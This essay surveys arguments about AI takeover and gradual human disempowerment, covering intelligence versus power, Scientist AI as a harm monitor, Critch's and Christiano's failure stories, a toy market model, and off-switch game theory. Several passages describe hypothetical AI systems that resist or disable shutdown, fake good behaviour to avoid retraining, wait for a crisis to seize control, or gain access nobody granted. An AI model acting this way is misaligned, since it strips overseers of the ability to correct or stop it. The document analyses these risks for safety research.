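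Kaplan, of Stanford University, cites the case as evidence that AI systems have no goals of their own, because the model finished its task and reported the results. But the model had also obtained, through skill alone, access that nobody had given it, so developers cannot assume that only they decide what a system can access. The case does not show that intelligence alone is enough, because people had given the model the instruction, the computer and the relaxed safeguards.

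### Where human power came from

The writer David Chapman disputes an argument common in introductions to AI risk, that humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that a more intelligent machine would dominate humans in the same way. He says that humans had no more power than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the technologies that made humans powerful began to accumulate through culture only a few thousand years ago. The industrial revolution then increased human power enormously, almost certainly without any rise in innate intelligence.

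Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, illustrates the same idea in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) by comparing two imaginary people, Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes mostly from the intelligence of the many people who lived between them.

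Grace infers that an AI somewhat cleverer than any human would not have technology somewhat better than humanity's. About 100,000 people worked for several years on the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. A machine a little cleverer than von Neumann might speed up such a project considerably, but it could not replace everyone else.

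Chapman probably understates what early humans could do. Long before farming, they had spread across most of the world and probably helped wipe out many large animals. Intelligence may still have mattered despite the long delay before modern technology. Chimpanzees have had just as long and have accumulated very little, so something about human minds must have made the accumulation possible. Grace suggests this may have been an ability to communicate, not a general increase in intelligence.

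AI systems would not have to repeat the delay, because they can learn from much of what humanity has written. Grace notes that not all knowledge is written down. People learn habits from one another, and a factory owner benefits from the designers' work without being able to explain it. Grace's best guess is still that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. The historical argument is therefore strong against the fear of one machine slightly cleverer than a person, but much weaker against the fear of MIRI's nation of tireless scientists.

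Grace also describes an economic obstacle. Most people gain influence by selling their work, but the income from an AI system's work goes to its owners. The system may produce more value than any employee and still own nothing. This limits its influence only while the owners themselves decide how to use the income, and they may ask the system to decide for them.

### Leaders who are not geniuses

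Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast with many guests from AI research, recalls in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that he once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. Someone then asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. The definition had conflated intelligence with power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most intelligent people, such as physicists, are not the most powerful.

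Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to work together. A president can command an army because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate. Games such as Go mislead people about this because their designers strip away everything except strategic reasoning. Patel accepts that a machine could have a politician's skills and ambitions, but points out that companies are training AI mainly for tasks such as coding, which have little to do with gaining power.

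The comparison with leaders shows that other qualities matter, but it is weaker evidence that intelligence doesn't. Height may be a poor guide to which professional basketball players earn the most, since nearly all of them are tall, but it helps a great deal in becoming one. Similarly, someone with very low intelligence would be unlikely to become president. Everyone in Patel's comparison also has a human brain, and the differences in intelligence among them may be a poor guide to the effect of a much larger difference.

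Legitimacy also matters more for governing people than for killing them, because a ruler needs millions of people to obey and someone who releases a dangerous virus does not. Patel's examples are therefore better evidence about whether an AI could rule than about whether it could cause human extinction. Building a weapon has usually required many willing people too, as the Manhattan Project did, but future technology might reduce that number.

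Patel, by contrast, argues that clever people can make their society powerful even when they gain little themselves. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him. Following the economist Garett Jones, Patel adds that IQ scores predict the success of nations much better than that of individuals, because clever people benefit those around them. The national figures are disputed, and wealth may raise scores through schooling and nutrition. But if Jones is right, studies of individuals underestimate what a large population of intelligent machines could do.

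### Why long plans may gain little from intelligence

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking. They argue that its advantage will be much smaller in planning over years, the skill a takeover would require.

Their main reason is that the world is hard to predict. A better weather model clearly beats a worse one over the next few days, but far enough ahead neither is more accurate than the seasonal average. They expect much the same in business and politics, where outcomes depend on many people who are hard to predict.

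A simple case shows why extra ability may bring so little. Suppose that any error in measuring a system doubles every day, and that a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches size Δ. If the error starts at size δ, the forecast lasts

T = log₂(Δ/δ) days.

If the starting error is one thousandth of Δ, forecasts stay useful for about 10 days. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only about 10 days. Even an intelligence far beyond any human's would need enormously better data to forecast a little further ahead.

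Barak and Edelman support this with men's scores on the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Those who later ran companies with at least 250 employees scored on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Doctors scored higher, at about 1.2, but earned only a third as much. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above the mean. The scores are consistent with their view, but clever people may also prefer medicine to management.

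Barak and Edelman also think that people facing a hostile AI would have AI tools of their own, such as tools for writing secure software, so critics are wrong to compare AI with humans working alone. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. The human executive could ask an AI adviser to explain how a decision would raise revenue or market share. The owners of the other firm might have to follow a strategy whose benefits nobody could check for years. Barak and Edelman argue that for AI to win control, systems with long-term goals would have to be far more useful than systems without them.

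Barak and Edelman doubt that training will easily produce systems with long-term goals. If a system is rewarded only at the end of a task, and each step has a 10% chance of ruining the attempt, about 35% of attempts survive ten steps but only 0.5% survive fifty. Developers can avoid this problem by rewarding short tasks, but then, they say, the system has little reason to develop long-term goals. An AI that writes code and is rewarded for each task separately gains nothing by doing badly on one task to make later ones easier.

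The description of training in *AI will change the world but won't take it over* is out of date. In 2022 the paper could say that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train AI systems for economically valuable work. A reader also pointed out, in a comment on the Alignment Forum's copy, that a system with a long-term goal might do well on short tasks just to prevent training from changing that goal.

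The argument from unpredictability also holds only if a planner must foresee events far in advance. A sailor cannot predict the wind for a whole voyage but still reaches port by adjusting the sails. An AI could similarly pursue a distant goal by gathering useful resources, keeping its options open and revising its plans more often than its opponents. Each decision would then need only a short forecast, and Barak and Edelman agree that intelligence helps most with those. A reader of their essay added that an AI would need only one long-term plan that people could not match, so the argument would have to rule out every such plan.

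Teams of humans and AIs may not stay ahead of AIs working alone either. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that in the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program could consistently beat a program playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partner no longer helps. If business strategy went the same way, a firm with a human chief executive would lose its advantage, although its owners might still want someone they could trust.

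### Superhuman intelligence without agency

If intelligence and agency are separate, people might be able to build an intelligent system without agency. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a design, called Scientist AI. They want it to be very intelligent but to have no goals and little ability to act. To explain and predict the world, one part of the system would produce theories that could explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability.

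They suggest using it to speed up scientific research and to restrain other AI systems. Before an AI agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the chance was too high. Suppose it gives a 70% probability to a theory on which the action has a 1% chance of causing harm, and 30% to a theory on which the chance is 40%. The overall chance is

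0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.127,

or nearly 13%. A system that used only its favourite theory would report 1% and might let the action through.

Kaplan believes a superintelligent AI would just wait for someone to give it a task, so no special design is necessary. Bengio and colleagues think developers must deliberately avoid giving AI agency, because ordinary training can produce systems with goals. Even if no AI ever chose its own goals, an agent given a goal by its owner could pursue it in harmful ways.

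A more serious objection to Scientist AI is that people can turn a predictor into an agent. A manager could ask which action would most increase profits, take that action, enter the results and ask again. The predictor would have no goal, but the two together would pursue profit, and most of the intelligence would come from the predictor. A short program could replace the manager. The forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to expect a similar arrangement, with chief executives leaving most big decisions to AI systems that act as oracles.

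The people in this loop still matter, because they choose the goal and can stop asking. But they may not understand why an action would work or notice its other effects. A reader of Kaplan's article argued that an AI without any will of its own could contribute to a catastrophe if it became part of a government's army or police force, because each official could blame someone else for what it did.

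Removing agency from a model would prevent the model itself from scheming to gain power, which is one route to takeover. People could still use the model's intelligence to gain power for themselves, and removing its agency would protect everyone else only if nearly all its users refrained from building a loop that lets it act as an agent.

### Whether intelligence includes social skill

The physicist and the politician in Patel's essay differ in intelligence only if the word excludes political skill. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, advises people discussing catastrophic risk to talk about capabilities rather than intelligence, partly to avoid arguments about consciousness. The capabilities that worry her include long-term planning, scientific research, manipulation and deception. Developers could in principle build these separately, but she expects them to develop together because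 they probably all improve as systems grow larger.

Skill at physics may not reliably bring trust and authority, but skill at winning trust is much more likely to bring trust. If future systems are better than people at politics and business as well as physics, the fact that physicists do not run the world offers little comfort.

However, counting every useful skill as intelligence again risks equating intelligence with power. Stalin achieved his goals partly because he controlled a party and a police force, and a definition this broad could count those as part of his intelligence. Barack and Jaegle (2022) accept something close to this in *Extended Intelligence*. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, including its tools, its language and the other agents around it. Changing the context will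 generally change the agent's performance. On this view, describing how capable an AI system is requires describing what it is connected to.

The debate is clearer if a system's capability includes any skill it would keep in a new position. A gifted negotiator who loses a job keeps the skill but loses access to the company's money and reputation. The dispute then becomes an empirical one about whether training in areas such as coding also produces political and social skill. Patel thinks the connection is weak, while Krakovna expects the skills to grow together. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives some reason for caution about both predictions because it argues that no single scale can measure general intelligence. Excellent results on one kind of task are therefore poor evidence about an AI system's other abilities, and an obvious mistake does not show that it lacks them.

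### Comparing AI with a society

Many of the critics' examples involve a single person, such as the Stone Age genius, the poor inventor or the physicist without political influence. But an AI system's owner can run thousands of copies of it and give them all whatever one copy has learned. A human expert's skill takes decades to acquire and is mostly lost when the expert dies. If human power comes from sharing knowledge and working in large groups, as Grace and Chapman argue, AI systems may be especially well suited to gaining power.

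Grace accepts that the total amount of AI thinking matters. AI systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. A hundred thousand copies of an AI system could do the work of the Manhattan Project's scientists and planners, perhaps very quickly. But most of the project's workers built and ran factories, and the copies would need machines or people to do that. They would also need chips and electricity, which someone else would own at first.

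Grace tests the takeover argument by applying it to corporations. They too pursue goals that differ from the public's, can do far more than any individual, and seek power. Grace says that if the argument were sound as it stands, we should expect corporations to destroy humanity. Corporations do cause serious problems, but other organisations have generally been able to contain them.

But corporations are still made up of people, who can refuse orders, leave or report crimes, and who need air and food like everyone else. A company staffed entirely by copies of one AI system would lack these restraints. This suggests that much of people's current safety from powerful organisations comes from the humans inside them, and that replacing those humans would remove it.

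### What insufficiency leaves open

The critics are right that intelligence alone is not enough for an AI to take over, and MIRI would probably agree. But a cause can be insufficient on its own and still make most of the difference. In a dry forest, for example, whether a fire starts depends mostly on whether there is a spark.

Suppose that a system's power equals its capability multiplied by its access. A system with no access then has no power, so capability alone is not enough. If capability grew a hundredfold over ten years while access grew threefold, capability would contribute more to the increase in power. Access would make the larger difference if companies instead connected barely improved systems to bank accounts, factories and weapons.

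To show that intelligence is not the main source of danger, the critics therefore need evidence that people will keep the other ingredients of power scarce and that capable systems will not be able to obtain them for themselves. The fact that intelligence cannot act alone is not enough. Patel's own forecast gives little support to the first claim. Patel doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone else, but expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways".

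## The case that the danger lies in how AI and society change each other

If automated firms beat human-run ones through ordinary competition, as Patel expects, people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how this might happen. They argue that companies, governments and cultures look after people partly because they need them, and that AI could remove this need. Human influence would then shrink even if every AI system did what its user asked.

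### Why institutions serve people

People influence large institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people for long, and Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more. A government that let its people starve would run out of taxpayers and soldiers, whatever rights its constitution gave them. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

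In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. A customer pays for coffee with money earned at another job, and farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because they earn money by doing so. If AI systems did nearly all the work more cheaply, wages would shrink and most of the money would go to whoever owned the systems. Businesses would then produce what those owners, or their software, would buy. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved to jobs that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take over those jobs too.

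Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. If a family's income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, the family is richer, but its share of all spending falls to a fiftieth of what it was. This is relative disempowerment, and the family might not notice it. In absolute disempowerment, the family could no longer afford food or housing, because AI-run companies would outbid it for land and energy.

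People would still own the AI systems, and those owners might keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise, and that some might in effect own themselves. They also cite an essay by Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution even though it started in a strong position. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example does not show that owners in general would lose it to AI systems. It is unclear whether humanity would count as disempowered if a few owners controlled everything and everyone else lost influence. Sienicki and Sienicki note that their measure of human influence leaves open how people share it.

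Culture has also always depended on people to repeat its ideas and customs, so a movement that killed all its followers died with them. This limited how harmful an idea could become. Kulveit and colleagues expect the limit to weaken once AI systems write, select and read much of what circulates. Their example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its conversations, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. A few lines of instructions could then make Llama 3.1, another company's model, behave similarly. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the harm was small. Sydney is an early case of AI output feeding back into AI, but it still needed people, who spread it largely because they found it fascinating.

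Governments need taxes, officials and soldiers, which has historically given them a reason to extend schooling and political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey, and people sometimes refuse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a Soviet submarine whose captain and political officer had both agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. An automated force would hesitate like this only if its designers had made it able to.

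Countries that live on oil suggest what can happen when a government needs its people less. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend much of their oil money on their citizens. But this may make Saudi Arabia the better illustration, because its citizens get free schooling, free health care and many public jobs yet have almost no say in who governs them, which is close to relative disempowerment. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions can evidently survive a large outside income. However, Norway still needs its people's work and taxes, so it does not show what would happen to a state that needed neither.

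### How each loss speeds the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to correct AI's effects on the economy or culture can weaken citizens' influence over the state. If AI companies took most of the income, for example, a government could tax them and pay every citizen an allowance. This would protect people's incomes, but citizens would no longer fund the government and would instead depend on payments it could cut off, which would give it power over them. Letting the state regulate AI-made media would create a similar problem, because officials would then control much of what voters see.

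Losses can also spread beyond the economy. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and the favourable laws that result raise their profits further. People who expect machines to take over a kind of work stop training for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

The same links can also help people. Voters who lose their jobs can elect a government that taxes AI companies, and a popular campaign can change the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect the harmful effects to outweigh the helpful ones because companies, states and individuals all gain something immediate from using more AI. This is plausible, but they give no measurements of how strong the links are.

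Sienicki and Sienicki point out that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to disempowerment. Showing that disempowerment would be permanent requires a further argument. The clearest one Kulveit and colleagues give is that a state with AI surveillance and an automated police force and army might stop protests before they grew, and people would then lose revolution as a last resort.

### Earlier accounts by Christiano and Critch

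In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already described a catastrophe without a sudden coup. He starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it is much harder to test whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps those that score well, so it gets better at pursuing easily measured goals much faster than at pursuing the others.

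A police force that used such methods to reduce reported crime might suppress complaints. For a while people would notice and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated to repair without more AI, which would again pursue something measurable. People would really be getting richer for some of this time, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

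The second half of Christiano's account is closer to the capability-centred one. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as good behaviour brought them more of it. A war or a serious cyberattack could change that by creating a crisis from which people could not recover without the machines. Generals might then give orders that nobody carried out. This part of the argument depends on systems understanding the world well enough to wait for an opportunity. Christiano attributes the dangers in both halves to a failure to build AI that tries to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if developers solved that problem.

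In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch (2021) describes processes that continue regardless of which agents carry them out. An everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep walking and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still reaches the restaurant. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to keep one member away.

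Critch thinks competition to produce could work the same way. In one story, technology companies sell software that does managers' work, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Automated mines, builders, utilities and robot factories begin to trade with each other, until together they can run without human input. They sell people cheap goods, so regulators cannot show that anyone has suffered. In the end they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

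Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves, whereas in the first story companies had stopped using banks. The ending is the same each time, and Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down one AI system or company might not be enough to prevent it. But an author can give any set of stories the same ending, so these stories illustrate what a robust process would look like but don't show that this one is robust.

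It is also unclear why the companies would let people die. Their shareholders need food and air, and an AI that faithfully served the shareholders would spend some of its output on keeping them alive. In Critch's story, the companies' real objectives come from training and differ from what anyone intended, so ordinary misalignment is part of the cause. A defender could answer that every board would prefer to go more slowly but would lose business if it slowed down alone, so each tells its AI to stop waiting for approval. Competition of this kind explains why the boards would lose oversight, but it is a much weaker explanation for extinction.

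By 2023, general surveys of AI risk included this kind of danger. Hendrycks and colleagues listed an "AI race" separately from rogue AI. They described the cause of the race as structural and traced the danger of rogue AI to the systems themselves.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes a decisive route to catastrophe from an accumulative one. On the decisive route, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On the accumulative route, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions in different parts of society. These disruptions amplify each other and weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each individual emission seems minor.

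In an illustrative scenario set in 2040, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals break into home networks through smart mirrors and refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and countries absorbed in their own crises cannot organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The attack would seriously damage any society, but in this scenario the earlier damage stops people from recovering.

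Gradual disempowerment can end quite differently from Kasirzadeh's scenario, with a rich and orderly society that people no longer direct. It is mostly a permanent loss without a disaster, whereas Kasirzadeh describes a disaster without recovery and therefore has to show that recovery would fail. One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites the spread of COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that a local shock can reach every country, but poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years.

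### A small model of a market

A simple calculation shows how people could lose ground in a market without anyone planning it. Suppose that some firms in the market have human managers and staff while AI systems run the others, and that the AI-run firms start with 1% of sales. Their odds are their sales divided by those of the human-run firms, or 1/99 at the start. Lower costs let them cut prices and expand, so the odds grow by a factor of 1.2 each period. After n periods,

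odds = 1.2ⁿ / 99 and share = odds / (1 + odds).

The AI-run firms have half the market when the odds reach 1, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.2, or about 25 periods.

| Periods | Share of AI-run firms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 20 | 28% |
| 25 | 49% |
| 30 | 71% |
| 40 | 94% |
| 50 | 99% |

The AI-run firms' share rises by only 5 percentage points in the first ten periods but by about 43 between the twentieth and the thirtieth, although their advantage never changes. Anyone who judged the trend by its first ten periods would probably underestimate it. The human-run firms' share can fall towards zero even while their sales grow every period. For example, if their sales grow by 5% a period, those of the AI-run firms grow by 26%.

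This calculation assumes only that the AI-run firms have a cost advantage. They don't need a plan or superhuman intelligence. A smaller advantage would produce the same result more slowly, and with a factor of 1.02 the firms would need about 232 periods to reach half the market. The kind of feedback Kulveit and colleagues describe would shorten the time. For example, if the firms used their profits to win a tax break once they had a fifth of the market, and this raised the factor from 1.2 to 1.4, they would pass half the market in period 22, four periods earlier than without the tax break.

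The model covers market share but does not directly measure political influence. People might own the AI-run firms and tax them for the benefit of everyone else. The model also assumes a constant advantage, which may not hold because some customers might pay extra to deal with a person.

### Resistance and interpretation

Now suppose that when the AI-run firms reach 40% of the market, after 23 periods, voters react by electing a government that imposes a tax large enough to cancel the whole cost advantage. The factor falls to 1, so the odds stay at about 2/3 and the share stays at 40% for as long as the tax lasts. A tax that cancels only half the advantage leaves a factor of 1.1, and the AI-run firms still pass half the market in period 28, two periods later than without the tax.

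Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out reactions of this kind. Feedback can reinforce a change or counteract it, as a thermostat does when a room gets too warm. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only reinforcing feedback and so describes a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

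History suggests people would resist. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise more easily than weavers did.

People also act on what they believe a change means, whether or not they are right. If enough customers believe that a healthy bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A forecast about AI could instead prevent what it predicts by frightening people into action. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by people's expectations of very advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists. In the market model, voters might impose the tax when the share is 5% because they expect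 it to reach 40%.

Jedlička expects conflict because people's interpretations will differ. Some people will depend on AI companies for their jobs or grow attached to AI companions, and may defend the technology. Others will resent systems that seem to limit their freedom. Countries may also diverge, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Communist Party controls much of China's economy. Jedlička therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely.

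The gradual accounts include some counteracting feedback, so it is somewhat unfair to say they contain only the reinforcing kind. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative route as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and mentions in a note a threshold beyond which counteracting feedback can no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, redistribution and protest at length. But both accounts present resistance mainly as something that fails or comes too late, with little about when it would succeed.

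The historical cases are also mixed evidence for Jedlička's view. Jedlička admits that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, and industrialisation continued. British workers gained more in later decades, through unions and the vote. One possible reason, based on the theory of Kulveit and colleagues, is that employers needed them. A strike works because the employer loses money without the strikers. The screenwriters could bargain because the studios needed their scripts, and they would have had much less leverage against a studio whose software wrote equally good ones.

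Timing matters because workers have the most leverage early, when AI has replaced few of them, but few feel threatened at that stage. Jedlička accepts that a state might suppress a revolt, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out.

### Competition between states and firms

Competition between countries could weaken even a timely response. In the model, the tax works only if the AI-run firms cannot escape it by moving to another country. Christiano expected that states that slowed down would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. In one version of Critch's story, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen their own rules or lose importance. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies might be those whose people have the least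 influence.

If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 5%, the second will be twice as large as the first after about 24 years. A government that compared the two might well drop its restrictions, even if most of its citizens supported them.

But people in the slower country would still be richer than before and could still govern themselves. They would lose control only if the faster country used its strength to coerce them. A large market can also defend its rules by applying the same tax to imports from AI-run firms, so that these firms gain nothing there by moving abroad. Competition has also sometimes raised standards, according to policy research that Critch cites. The argument from competition is therefore strongest for small countries that act alone, and for military uses of AI, where falling behind may leave a country unable to defend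 itself. Agreements between countries, or legal rules for AI systems, might reduce the competitive pressure.

### How much capability the account needs

The factor of 1.2 in the market model is an implicit assumption about capability. The AI-run firms gain market share only because AI does the work better or more cheaply than people do. If the factor were 1, their share would stay at 1%, and if it were lower, their share would shrink.

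A low price can make up for poor quality. Suppose a person charges $400 for a report that is worth $500 to a client, while an AI system produces one that is worth $300 and costs $10. The client gains $100 from the person's report and $290 from the AI's. Tax rules may also give AI some of its advantage. If an employer pays a worker $100 and owes another $30 in payroll tax, a system that does the same job for $120 is cheaper for the employer, even though it costs more before tax. Kulveit and colleagues include this tax imbalance among the pressures to automate.

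Important parts of the economy and culture could start to drift away from human values while AI still needs human partners. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. The drift could begin if those teams win business with work that reflects human values less well.

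Completing the process would take much more capability. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI can eventually match or outperform people in nearly every kind of thinking. They include a chart, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and collapse later, but before automation is complete. The early rise makes sense because a machine that does half of a job can make the person who does the other half more valuable. The argument about the state depends on AI being able to replace officials, police officers and soldiers, and much of that work also requires capable robots.

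Other writers make similar assumptions. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by Critch of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control in a way that leads to its extinction. The estimate covers the period after the development of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks). Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces gradual loss of control to the interactions of many agents and sudden loss of control to the actions of one. But Chin's gradual route also begins with AI systems with general capabilities. The paper's description of this route lists the systems' competence as variable, while its summary table lists them as competent.

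Gradual disempowerment therefore also depends on capability, but a different sort from the one that most worries MIRI. It requires AI that can do nearly everything well enough and cheaply enough, even if it is not brilliant at anything. Suppose progress stopped once AI could do every job as well as a competent professional, at a tenth of the cost. MIRI's nation of brilliant scientists would never exist, but nearly every employer would still have a reason to replace its staff. People's influence would then depend mainly on what they did to keep it while employers and governments still needed them.

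## The case that the rules of dealing between humans and AI decide the outcome

Some writers think that while AI still needs people, people could set rules that make cooperation worthwhile even for a powerful AI with goals of its own. They claim that one system could trade peacefully while an equally capable one tries to seize control, because the rules around them reward different conduct.

The claim draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the moves open to them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. Payoffs measure how well a result serves a player's goals, so an AI can have them without having feelings. A combination of moves is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own move. Driving on the left in Britain and on the right in France are both equilibria,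 since anyone who switched sides alone would probably crash, and the difference between them has nothing to do with driving skill.

### An AI that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can stop a person from switching it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can take an action without asking, propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off.

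Suppose an AI assistant thinks that an action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to its user and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If the assistant waits, and the user always judges rightly, the user allows the good action and stops the bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The assistant's goal is to benefit the user, and the user's decision to press the off switch is evidence that the assistant's action would not have done so. Instrumental convergence therefore gives the assistant no reason to disable the switch here, and the assistant has a reason to leave it alone even though nobody gave it a rule about shutdown.

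But people make mistakes. If the user chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e.

This is more than 4 only when e is below 1/3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. They model adult error more favorably, assuming that people err mostly when little is at stake.

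### When the AI is too sure, or unsure about the wrong thing

The more confident the assistant is that an action is good, the less often the user must err for waiting to be worthwhile. If it is 99% sure, waiting helps only if the user errs less than about 2% of the time. If it is completely sure, waiting gains nothing even if the user never errs, and makes things worse if the user sometimes does. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result in a different model, in which an AI facing a fallible person leaves its switch working only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out, however, that a very uncertain robot would defer so often that it would be of little use, so companies have a commercial reason to reduce the uncertainty that keeps the switch working.

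The AI's confidence also has to be accurate. Suppose the true odds are still 80 to 20, but the assistant puts them at 99 to 1, and its user is wrong 10% of the time. Waiting is actually worth 6.8 and acting 4, but the assistant estimates about 8.9 for waiting and 9.7 for acting, so it acts.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an AI can have the right odds and still be uncertain about the wrong thing. In CIRL, an AI learns what people want from their behaviour. In one example, there is a 10% chance that the AI's formula for its user's preferences has a plus sign where there should be a minus. The AI is uncertain about one fact about the user, but not about the formula. When that fact makes an action worth −50 to the user, the faulty AI values it at +54 and carries it out, even if the user orders a shutdown. This happens in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5,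 while the most the user can ever gain is 2. Programming the AI to obey the shutdown command regardless of its other reasoning restores a positive average of 0.9, but only if the AI cannot avoid the situations in which the command works.

The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows at least as much as the robot about whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two its code suits. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, but new code on the old system crashes the computer. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and waits for approval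 only with new code, the average is 1.75. The best assistant therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though the user never errs and both want the same result.

Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that observes everything the user observes never needs to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) highlights a similar point from the original paper, that an AI with another source of the same information may prefer to disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. An AI therefore defers only while people know something useful that it cannot learn another way. People will probably know fewer such things as AI becomes more capable, so the off-switch game protects best against systems that still have much to learn from people.

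### Why two sides with different goals might fight

The robot in the off-switch game is trying to help, but *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers roughly human-level systems whose goals conflict with people's. Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that current law pushes such systems and people towards war.

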